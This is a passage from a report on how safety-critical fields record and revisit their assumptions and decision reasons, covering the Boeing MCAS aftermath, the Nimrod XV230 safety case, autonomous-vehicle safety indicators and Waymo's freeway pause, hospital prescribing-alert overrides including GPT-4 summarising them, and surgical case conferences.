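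The guidance also gave Boeing's engineers little reason to look for their own evidence. The FAA required manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they did not have to justify using the standard figure.

### Removing the need for a fast response

When the FAA allowed the aircraft back into service in November 2020, it required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. It did not replace the four-second assumption with a better number. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and stops while the pilots can still raise the nose with the column alone. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots received new training.

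A search for other failures that depended on a quick response also found one unrelated to the sensors. In extremely rare circumstances, a fault in the flight-control computers could command the stabiliser to move and leave the pilots little time to intervene. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops such commands.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to write rules on assumptions of this kind. The rules would require makers of modified airliners to use realistic pilot response times in their safety assessments, update the assessments after each significant design change, and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind them.

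## The Nimrod safety case and the monitoring of assumptions after it

Congress wanted aircraft makers to revisit their safety assessments after each significant design change. That helps only if the original assessment was a serious attempt to find out whether the aircraft was safe. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) paid for a full safety case for the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft. About eighteen months after it was completed, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan because of a hazard that the safety case had listed.

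The Nimrod case concerned ageing pipes and fuel couplings, but it is relevant to AI because anyone who argues that a system is safe can make the same mistake of starting from that conclusion. This includes the AI companies that now write risk arguments for their models.

### How engineers build a safety case

Most safety standards require a developer to produce a prescribed set of evidence, such as test results. Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* says a safety case adds a new requirement: the developer must also state the argument leading from the evidence to the claim.

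Engineers usually arrange the argument as a tree, with the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use at the top. They split this claim into smaller ones, explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one, and keep splitting until they can support each claim directly with evidence. A sound case for the Nimrod might have claimed that a fuel fire in a certain compartment was acceptably unlikely. The argument would be that a fire needs both fuel and something hot enough to ignite it, and that the two could not meet there. The evidence might be leak records, tests of the insulation on the hot pipes, and drawings showing where spilled fuel would drain.

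Someone who knew that the couplings leaked could object to that argument at once. In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) judge a case by its efficiency, which is how easily a sceptical reviewer can find the flaws in this way, by examining single steps without testing the whole system.

Engineers also keep a *hazard log*, a list of the things that could go wrong. An entry normally gives the hazard's causes, severity, likelihood and controls, and whether any work remains. Severity and likelihood together determine whether the risk is tolerable, much as Boeing's ratings determined how much analysis a failure needed. The Health Foundation adds that a safety case should show that someone is monitoring whether the controls work.

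### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a surveillance mission over Helmand province. Shortly after it refuelled from a tanker aircraft, the crew received fire and smoke warnings. They carried out their emergency drills and turned towards Kandahar, but the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode about six minutes after the first warning. All 14 people on board died.

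Charles Haddon-Cave, then an aviation barrister, led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct in a *dry bay*, a compartment next to a fuel tank. The manufacturers created the danger in three steps, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending it for an extra cooling system in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

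Fuel leaks had occurred in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004, four months before the safety case was completed, the duct on another Nimrod ruptured. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

### "Safe anyway"

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. The MOD team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

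The log did include the danger, as Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot-air duct. BAE Systems left that entry "Open" and "Unclassified", meaning that the work on it was unfinished and nobody had rated the risk. In total, the company left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for "further work". Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

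The MOD team could have discovered this by counting the entries marked "Open", but its members did not read the reports carefully. They accepted the work, then rated the remaining hazards themselves on what Haddon-Cave considered an unrealistic basis, classing H73 as "Tolerable". George Baber, who led the team, later told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". According to Army Technology, he thought it deserved a higher grade, which would have led to further action.

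QinetiQ was supposed to catch such errors. It sent an inadequately briefed employee to the critical handover meeting, asked no searching questions, and signed off the work even though none of its staff had read any of the BAE Systems reports.

Haddon-Cave's explanation is that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case was supposed to test that belief, but they assumed its conclusion in advance and treated the exercise as paperwork. One would expect people who thought this way to give an "improbable" rating.

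Thirty years is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose fires of this kind would destroy one aircraft in the fleet every 20 years on average. The chance of seeing none in 30 years would still be

$$e^{-30/20} \approx 0.22,$$

or more than one in five. The aircraft had also changed. The early decades could show nothing about refuelling equipment installed in about 1989, and the RAF had been flying its ageing Nimrods harder since the late 1990s. If the authors had written "we assume the aircraft is safe because of its record" as an assumption in the safety case, a reader could have raised either objection.

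The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, might have raised them anyway. None of them helped draw up the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

The MOD team was also under heavy pressure. In Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave describes a drive to cut the logistics organisation's costs by 20% while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were adding to its work. An internal review in 1998 had warned that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod's safety, but officials dismissed parts of it as "crew-room level, emotive comment". Baber said he had felt "abandoned" after the MOD removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the failures but did not excuse them.

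Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash. Investigators who know where a fire began are prone to hindsight bias, but this is a weak objection in the case of the duct, because H73 was in the log before the accident. It is a stronger objection in the case of the refuelling overflow, which Haddon-Cave identified as the most likely source of fuel using evidence that the RAF's own board of inquiry had not had.

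### Twelve faults and the "risk case"

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod's safety case was typical of many military ones. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, restates the Review's list of their faults:

1. They are too long, repetitive and full of impenetrable detail.
2. Their language is obscure.
3. They give minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.
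4. For older aircraft, they are often little more than a trawl through decades-old design papers.
5. Outside consultants write them, sometimes without ever having seen the aircraft.
6. The people who fly and maintain the aircraft contribute too little.
7. They cost too much for the risks they deal with.
8. They describe the aircraft as designed and ignore its age.
9. Their authors write them to comply with regulations, and tend to give the answer the customer wants.
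10. Auditors check the process and not the content.
11. They argue that the aircraft is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.
12. Once finished, they sit on a shelf.

Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints several years earlier, including that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was any good.

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep the method but rename the document a "risk case", to make clear that its purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. Each aircraft type would have one risk case for its whole life, backed by a single risk register. The regulator and the armed services would write it themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. He wanted it to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He proposed defining it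 as reasonable confirmation that the people responsible were keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable.

The new name does not seem to have replaced the old one, since Ministry of Defence guidance still uses the term "Safety Case". The guidance lists among the benefits that recording safety decisions in writing helps an organisation whose staff change often and whose corporate memory is poor.

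*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a more practical remedy than a new title, which does not stop an author from looking only for supporting evidence. It would make the search for *defeaters*, reasons why the argument might be wrong, a documented part of the case. Engineers would record each defeater and how they answered it, as they already do with hazards in the log. They could also write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. For the Nimrod, someone would have had to write down why an overflow could not reach the duct.

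In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised "unreservedly". The Ministry of Defence also apologised after the Review came out, and noted that it had already stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air.

Defenders of safety cases object to how critics have used the accident. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, complains that a critical paper gave far more space to Nimrod than to researchers who had found benefits. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) attributes part of the failure to the organisations that produced the safety case. This seems right, because the method did identify H73 and people then mishandled it. But if the method works only in conscientious organisations, it offers little protection in the ones that need it most.

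There is also no good evidence on how much safety cases help. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence of safety cases' effectiveness as a regulatory tool, and Wilkinson concedes that major accidents are rare and that it is hard to show a document prevented one.

### Tying an assumption to a measurement

Even a safety case written honestly goes out of date. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* quotes a requirement that engineers check any change in a system's use against the assumptions in its safety case, but notes that standards offer little advice on how to do this. One change may require many others, and poorly structured paperwork makes them hard to find.

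Engineers can get an earlier warning that an assumption is false if they choose in advance a measurement that would show it. The Nimrod's managers had obvious measurements to choose from, and Haddon-Cave criticised them for not monitoring the trend in fuel leaks and not analysing past duct failures.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires such measurements and calls them *safety performance indicators*. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that each indicator consists of a metric, a threshold and the claim in the safety case that depends on it. Unlike an ordinary performance figure, which shows only that something has got worse, a breached indicator identifies the claim that no longer holds and so triggers a review of that part of the argument.

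A *lagging* indicator counts harm that has already happened. A *leading* indicator counts events that tend to come before harm, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

An invented example shows why. A company runs driverless cars on freeways, and its safety case claims that they will seriously injure someone in a construction zone no more than once in 100 million miles. Its engineers assume that a car passes an active construction closure every 1,000 miles, which makes 100,000 closures in 100 million miles. They also assume that one in every 100 wrongful entries into a closure would cause a serious injury. If *r* is the share of closures that the cars wrongly enter, the claim holds only if

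$$100{,}000 \times r \times \frac{1}{100} \le 1, \quad\text{so}\quad r \le \frac{1}{1{,}000}.$$

The metric is *r* and the threshold is 1 in 1,000. The fleet drives 2 million freeway miles a month and passes 2,000 closures. In testing, the cars entered only 1 closure in 10,000, so the engineers expect an entry about once every five months. They decide to reopen the safety case if there are two entries in one month.

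| True share of closures entered | Expected entries a month | Chance of two or more in a month | Average time between serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (as in testing) | 0.2 | 2% | 42 years |
| 1 in 1,000 (the threshold) | 2 | 59% | 4 years |
| 1 in 200 | 10 | over 99% | 10 months |

If the cars perform as they did in testing, the company will have a false alarm about once in five years. If they have deteriorated to the threshold, the company has a 93% chance of finding out within three months. A company that waited for injuries would typically see the first one after about four years.

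After a breach, staff look for the root cause and choose a response that matches the added risk. Ratiu and colleagues mention lower speeds, limits on where the cars may drive and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. The engineers then update the safety case, the software and sometimes the indicators.

The invented indicator has weaknesses that real ones could easily share. A car that fails to recognise a closure will not report entering it, so the company needs an independent source, such as the highway agency's list of closures, to compare with the cars' locations. The figure of one injury per 100 entries is also an assumption and needs its own indicator. The arithmetic treats entries as independent, but cars running the same software may all make the same mistake at the same closure.

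Ratiu and colleagues add that a claim can be false while its indicator shows no problem, and that no company can attach an indicator to every claim in a large safety case. They suggest monitoring the indicators too. If a serious event occurs without a warning from any lower-level indicator, the set of indicators was inadequate. Their proposal is early work, with no results from a real fleet.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 also lets whoever writes the safety case define what "safe" means. A company could therefore meet all its thresholds by setting them leniently.

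### Waymo's freeway pause

An assumption of this kind failed publicly in November 2026 at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

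On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the DMV called the cars' repeated entry into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety. It noted that this had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps that followed similar incidents on 18 May. The ban will remain until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

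Waymo complied and also stopped freeway rides outside California while it evaluated performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the other places with freeway rides. The wider pause makes sense if cars in those cities run much the same software, since the Burlingame incident would then cast doubt on all of them. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

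Anyone who sends driverless cars onto freeways assumes they will recognise a closed work area and stay out of it. That assumption failed at Burlingame. So did the assumption that the corrective steps taken after May had solved the problem, which is more troubling because Waymo already had a warning. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was the company's second halt to freeway rides in the state that year. After the first, someone at Waymo must have decided that the cars were ready to return, and a later reviewer would most want to see the record of that decision.

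The press reports explain the regulator's reasons much better than the company's. They do not show what Waymo changed after May, what evidence persuaded it that the changes had worked, or who approved the return. They also do not show whether Waymo had an indicator for entering closures, what threshold it had set, or whether the cars had breached it before the DMV stepped in. The company discussed UL 4600 in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), but that was six years before the decision. Waymo may well have a thorough internal record, but outsiders cannot tell whether it reasoned carefully and was wrong or did not ask the question.

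EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo is continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists. Such tests could supply evidence that a correction works, but they would take a lot of driving. The cars would have to pass about 3,000 closures in a row without entering one for us to be 95% confident that they meet even the invented threshold of 1 in 1,000.

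## Hospital prescribing alerts: what doctors write when they overrule the computer

The public has not seen Waymo's reasons for thinking its cars could return to freeways, if the company wrote them down. Hospitals have been collecting doctors' reasons for overruling software for about two decades. Their prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings and prompts any doctor who goes ahead anyway to explain why, which has produced millions of short records.

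The software checks each new prescription against the patient's record, including allergies and current medicines. Suppose a man who takes nitroglycerin for chest pain asks for sildenafil (Viagra). Both drugs lower blood pressure, and together they can lower it dangerously. Someone has written a rule listing that pair, so a warning appears when the doctor orders sildenafil. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning, which typically requires picking a reason from a menu or typing one.

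Most of these systems use hand-written rules, not machine learning. Still, much like someone using an AI tool, the doctor is busy, interrupted by advice that is often wrong, and responsible for the decision.

### Whether doctors did what they said they would

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug-interaction warnings in 36 primary care practices attached to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The setting was favourable because the hospital group had already removed many false alarms from its roughly 5,000 rules. They examined the middle of three warning levels, which covered combinations likely to cause serious injury. At the highest level, doctors could not proceed without stopping one of the drugs, and at the lowest, warnings did not interrupt their work. Between 2009 and 2011, prescribers overrode about 15,000 of the mid-level warnings, or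 60% of those they received.

The researchers picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides at random from each, 496 in all. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 338 of them (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

A pharmacist then read the patients' charts for the 338 appropriate overrides to see whether they bore out the stated reason.

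| Reason chosen | Overrides checked | What the pharmacist looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | A test ordered within a set time | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | The recommended change, or suitable monitoring | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Enough time on both drugs to tell | 63 (81%) |
| Other, with nothing typed | 80 | A possible reason anywhere in the notes | 70 (88%) |

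"Will monitor" was the most common reason and the least reliable. In nearly two-thirds of these cases, nobody ordered the test in time, though doctors had three weeks to order a clotting test for a patient on warfarin and twelve weeks to order a lithium level. Some doctors may have meant to order the test and forgotten, so the failures were not necessarily all false statements, but the hospital had still accepted a risk because it expected a test. A reminder on the day the deadline passed would have been an easy review trigger to set, since the software already let doctors order tests while overriding an alert.

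The bottom row covers doctors who chose "Other" and typed nothing. The notes still usually contained a plausible justification, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. However, a chart is more likely to contain some possible reason than a particular lab order, so the percentages in the table are not strictly comparable.

The 68.2% figure also needs care because the verdict on an override depended partly on which box the doctor ticked. The researchers sent overrides marked "already tolerated" or "Other" to the chart review, and the published counts imply that all of them were counted as appropriate, compared with only 121 of the 218 marked "will monitor." Counting only the overrides that the panel approved and the charts supported leaves 214 of 496, or 43%. Both figures describe the group's heaviest overriders and probably make its doctors as a whole look worse than they were.

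### Four million overrides in Riyadh

Doctors at King Saud University Medical City in Riyadh faced many more warnings and recorded much less. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million warnings in the medical city's two hospitals between June 2015 and December 2017. That is about 4,700 a day, and more than three for every medicine ordered for an inpatient. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them.

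Four in five warnings were about duplicate drugs, and ordinary prescribing could trigger them. For example, a doctor prescribing 9 milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which the software could flag as duplicates.

Doctors chose the menu option "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of the overrides. For another 43.4% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the warning. None of the menu's options described the patient. They recorded who had looked at the warning, or that someone had used clinical judgement. The menu therefore recorded the answer to "who decided?", one of Brandes's ten questions, but gave doctors nowhere to enter their reasons.

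The software then prompted the doctor to type a reason. Doctors did so for about one override in 300, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. They had sampled the main types of warning about equally, and weighting the results by how common each type was raises the figure to roughly 87%. Most doctors probably had a good reason and saw no point in explaining it to a program that had just wrongly flagged two tablets as an error. But the dangerous overrides looked the same in the record. For warnings about newly recorded drug allergies, the pharmacists judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate.

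Results elsewhere vary so much that an override rate means little by itself. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of warnings. Reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. An override may come from fatigue, but *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that it may also come from a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision.

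### Complaints that led to broken rules

A doctor's typed reason can help find a fault in the software even when it is useless for judging that doctor's decision. At Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group that Slight and colleagues had studied, a student researcher reading override comments noticed that some sounded furious. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) investigated whether these doctors' complaints were justified.

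The study covered all rule-based advice of a certain type, including reminders to order tests or start a drug. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules set off at least one alert, and 120 of those received ten or more typed comments. For each of these 120 rules, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. The reviewer classed a rule as broken if at least one alert contradicted the rule's stated logic, and as improvable if the rule didn't account for something important in the chart. A second reviewer checked the classifications.

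They found that 62 of the 120 rules with enough comments to examine were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 had no fault. The 75 broken or improvable rules made up 27% of all those in use, and the true share could be higher because nobody investigated the rules with few comments.

One misfire was enough to count a rule as broken, but some of the faults were serious. One rule was meant to warn doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had a low potassium level or no recent test. If a blood sample had spoiled, the laboratory entered "hemolyzed" instead of a number, and the alert went off regardless of the patient's other results. Doctors typed that the potassium was 4.3, which is normal. After staff corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a common heart medicine, for patients already taking one called carvedilol, and one doctor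 commented, "you are stupid". The drug database listed carvedilol under "alpha/beta blocker", a category that the rule's author had left out.

The faults had persisted because hospitals kept override reasons for audit and seldom passed them to anyone who could fix a rule. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found a similar problem between clinicians. Some override reasons left something for a colleague to handle, even though other users often cannot see them.

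To help hospitals that cannot read every comment, Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways to rank rules by how likely they were to be faulty. The simplest used the share of a rule's alerts that drew a comment. The second used the share of comments containing words or punctuation from a list of signs of annoyance. The third used a naïve Bayes classifier, a basic statistical program that learned from hand-labelled examples which words marked a comment as worth investigating.

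| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (for comparison) | about 12 | 0.5 |
| How often doctors commented | 8 | 0.487 |
| Signs of annoyance | 16 | 0.723 |
| Naïve Bayes classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Counting comments did no better than chance. The list of words that express annoyance did almost as well as the classifier and took far less work. Partners decided that its staff could read every comment, so the team that maintains the rules now gets a daily email of all new ones, with the cranky ones highlighted.

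Several things may explain why typed comments were useful in Boston and mostly gibberish in Riyadh. The Boston doctors who commented often did so because something annoyed them, and many made claims that anyone could check against the chart. The purpose also differed. An investigator looking for a faulty alert rule needs only one accurate complaint out of 50, whereas someone reviewing a patient's care needs that patient's record to be accurate.

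Doctors can't comment on an alert that never appeared, so override comments don't reveal the cases an alert missed. The trigger for the invented sepsis alert earlier in this report had the same weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts how hundreds of American hospitals used a real sepsis model, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Comments might have exposed the false alarms, but the missed cases could be found only by comparing the alerts with patients' diagnoses.

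Override counts may not reveal why staff override an alert. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding drug-interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of one, which appeared when an infectious patient lacked the right isolation precautions, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic. Interviews turned up several causes, including one that the dashboards could not have shown: Mayo had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, but the alert's rule had stayed the same.

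### Language models as readers of comments

Reading every comment is a lot of work at a large hospital. Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 in a year. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, gave 3,919 of them, covering eight alerts, to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked it to group and summarise the reasons. Two physicians independently did the same. Five experts then scored all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

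GPT-4 scored higher for completeness (3.4 against 2.7) and about the same for clarity, accuracy and usefulness. People get tired of long lists and misread things. For example, doctors had dismissed an alert about preventing blood clots because the patient was "ambulatory", meaning up and walking. One physician took the word to mean an outpatient clinic and another left the point out, while GPT-4 interpreted it correctly. Liu and colleagues estimated that summarising the comments on all 195 alerts that had at least 20 comments would cost about $8.

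Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so summarising is probably no longer the difficulty. Liu and colleagues did not test whether any alert got better as a result, and they left the rewriting of rules to experts. An earlier paper, *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023), explored having a model suggest the improvements. Somebody still has to open the charts, as the reviewer in Boston did, and find out whether the complaint is true.

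A more ambitious idea is to train AI systems directly on the overrides. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes this for long-term conditions such as heart failure, where a clinician sees recommendations about the same patients every day and the results appear within weeks or months. However, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that a system trained on clinicians' responses may perpetuate their poor decisions. Nearly a third of the overrides in Slight and colleagues' sample put patients at risk. A model that treated every override as a correction would learn to suppress the warning about sildenafil and nitroglycerin. The proposal is safer where later outcomes can show which overrides were mistakes.

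### What researchers measure about AI advice

Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of responding physicians used AI professionally, more than double the share in 2023. Researchers have long counted how often doctors reject prescribing alerts, so one would expect them to do the same for AI advice.

Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, looked for figures on how often clinicians agreed with AI tools, overrode them or relied on them. They found 11 studies comparing AI tools with ordinary care or older software, and none reported these figures. Their search covered only primary care and ended in June 2025, so newer studies may report them. One of the 11 tools had learned to predict which reminders about shingles vaccination clinicians would respond to, and hid the others.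 That is probably harmless for a vaccine reminder, but it would be a poor way to choose which drug interactions to warn about.

Without these measurements it is hard to say why a tool fails to help. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but the trial did not measure which. If they had briefly noted their reason each time they departed from the model's answer, the researchers would have had some evidence of the cause.

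Prescribing software requires a reason only when the doctor disagrees, but with AI advice it may be more important to record why the doctor agrees. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 46% of mammograms correctly, down from 82%, and inexperienced ones rated 20% correctly, down from 80%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product's would be, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. But a hospital that recorded reasons only for overrides would have no explanation of any of these errors, because the radiologists had agreed with the suggestions.

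Sánchez therefore endorses advice that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. The Riyadh figures show what is likely to happen if a hospital demands this thousands of times a day. Hospitals would do better to ask rarely, when the stakes are high, and to ask for a fact that someone can check. For other alerts, counting overrides may be enough. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (2026) suggests breaking override rates down by specialty and seniority, since a senior specialist who rejects most alerts and a junior doctor who accepts most of them may point to different problems. It also proposes that a hospital retune the tool or consider withdrawing it if alerts keep increasing but clinicians do not act on more of them.

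### How much AI output belongs in the medical record

AI tools leave behind much more data than the line or two from a prescribing alert, and doctors are unsure what to do with it. In *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* (2026), Mostafapour, Fortier and colleagues analysed 46 cases in which Canadian physicians asked a medicolegal helpline about AI. Many concerned AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Some callers wanted to know whether a draft or recording held outside the main system was part of the patient's medical record, and whether they would have to hand it over on request. According to Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026), a single transcription tool can generate audio, a transcript, summaries, draft notes and system logs, each with its own privacy and disclosure risks.

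Some medical writers want detailed records of how AI was used. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that when a prediction about a particular patient contributes to a decision, the record identify the output the clinician reviewed, its main limitations and the clinician's interpretation. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* (2025), on colorectal surgery, says records should state the role and extent of AI in decisions and treatment.

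Recording why they overruled an alert can also help doctors defend themselves against negligence claims. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has reportedly received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that declining to follow an AI system should not in itself make a doctor liable, even if the system is more accurate on average. A doctor who recorded a clinical reason at the time would still find that argument easier to make.

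The case for keeping less comes mainly from lawyers. James Flynn warns, on a page of the law firm Epstein Becker Green, that keeping too much creates risk in litigation and that surplus AI material makes the clinical note less clear. His colleague Alaap Shah would divide the material into three groups. Content that a clinician has reviewed would go into the medical record. Drafts and advice would follow a retention policy, under which they may be deleted after a set time. Logs and confidence scores would go into a separate technical file, which the organisation could use to show that it managed the risk responsibly.

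Privacy is another reason to store fewer transcripts, since any of them could leak. *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Liability* (2026) tells physicians to adjust AI tools so that they retain as little as possible. It also tells them to document all their clinical decisions independently of the tool, so it does not support recording fewer reasons.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether hospitals should keep transcripts. Sun and colleagues proposed keeping them for a limited time so that clinicians and patients could check AI-written summaries against what people actually said. *Response to Sun and Colleagues* objects that hospitals have never required transcripts for summaries that doctors write unaided, and that an AI-written summary has no greater need for one once a doctor has reviewed and edited it. The point about consistency is fair, but it relies on the doctor's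 review to catch errors. A doctor who skims an AI draft may sign a summary containing something nobody said, and once the transcript is gone there may be no way to show it. The mammogram experiment gives some reason to doubt that professionals reliably notice a machine's mistakes.

The two camps disagree less about recording the doctor's reasons than they seem to. Shah wants the medical record to be a clean statement of clinical reasoning and evidence, which leaves room for a sentence saying what the AI recommended and why the doctor did otherwise. The raw output can go in the separate file, provided the file identifies the patient's case and the model version, and the hospital keeps it for as long as someone might need to question the decision. Flynn's worry about litigation is a weaker reason to delete the file, because material that would embarrass a hospital in court may be what a patient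 or a later reviewer needs to find out what went wrong.

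## Medicine's case conferences and the loss of funding for a national library

A hospital that keeps an AI system's output and the doctor's reasons still needs a time for someone to read them. Many departments already hold a regular *morbidity and mortality conference*, where staff review cases in which a patient died or had a complication. Surgeons and anaesthetists began holding these meetings in the early twentieth century. In 1983 the body that accredits American training programmes for doctors began requiring every programme to review cases in some way.

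Most of the evidence on these conferences comes from surgery and does not involve AI. But they are the closest thing medicine has to a routine later review, so a serious error involving AI may well be reviewed at one.

### From choosing a case to acting on it

De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023) write in *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* that there is no agreed best way to run a conference. Usually, either a designated clinician, such as the moderator, picks the cases, or the department sets criteria, such as a certain severity of harm. Some hospitals draw on a register of complications built into the electronic record, which makes it harder to overlook an awkward case. In the research reviewed in *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, surgical departments mostly met weekly and medical ones monthly.

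The presenter is often a doctor who treated the patient, and who therefore knows the details best but may feel ashamed of what happened. A trainee may also be presenting to the people who decide their career. The presenter tells the story in order, then adds any relevant research and the department's own complication figures. A moderator leads the discussion, encourages people to speak who otherwise might not, and steers the group away from blame.

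The group asks what went wrong and which of the department's working practices allowed it. De Vos and her co-authors advise against conclusions such as "be more careful next time". The group should work out what would help people to be careful, then write down each action, who will take it, how, and by when. At a later meeting, someone checks whether each action was taken.

### Whether conferences change practice

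Researchers know little about whether these conferences make patients safer. Steel, Janda and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation*, found 16 eligible studies, 13 of which used surveys, mainly to ask people who run or attend the conferences whether the conferences work. Death and complication rates would be more convincing evidence, but they change for many reasons, so the effect of a conference is hard to isolate.

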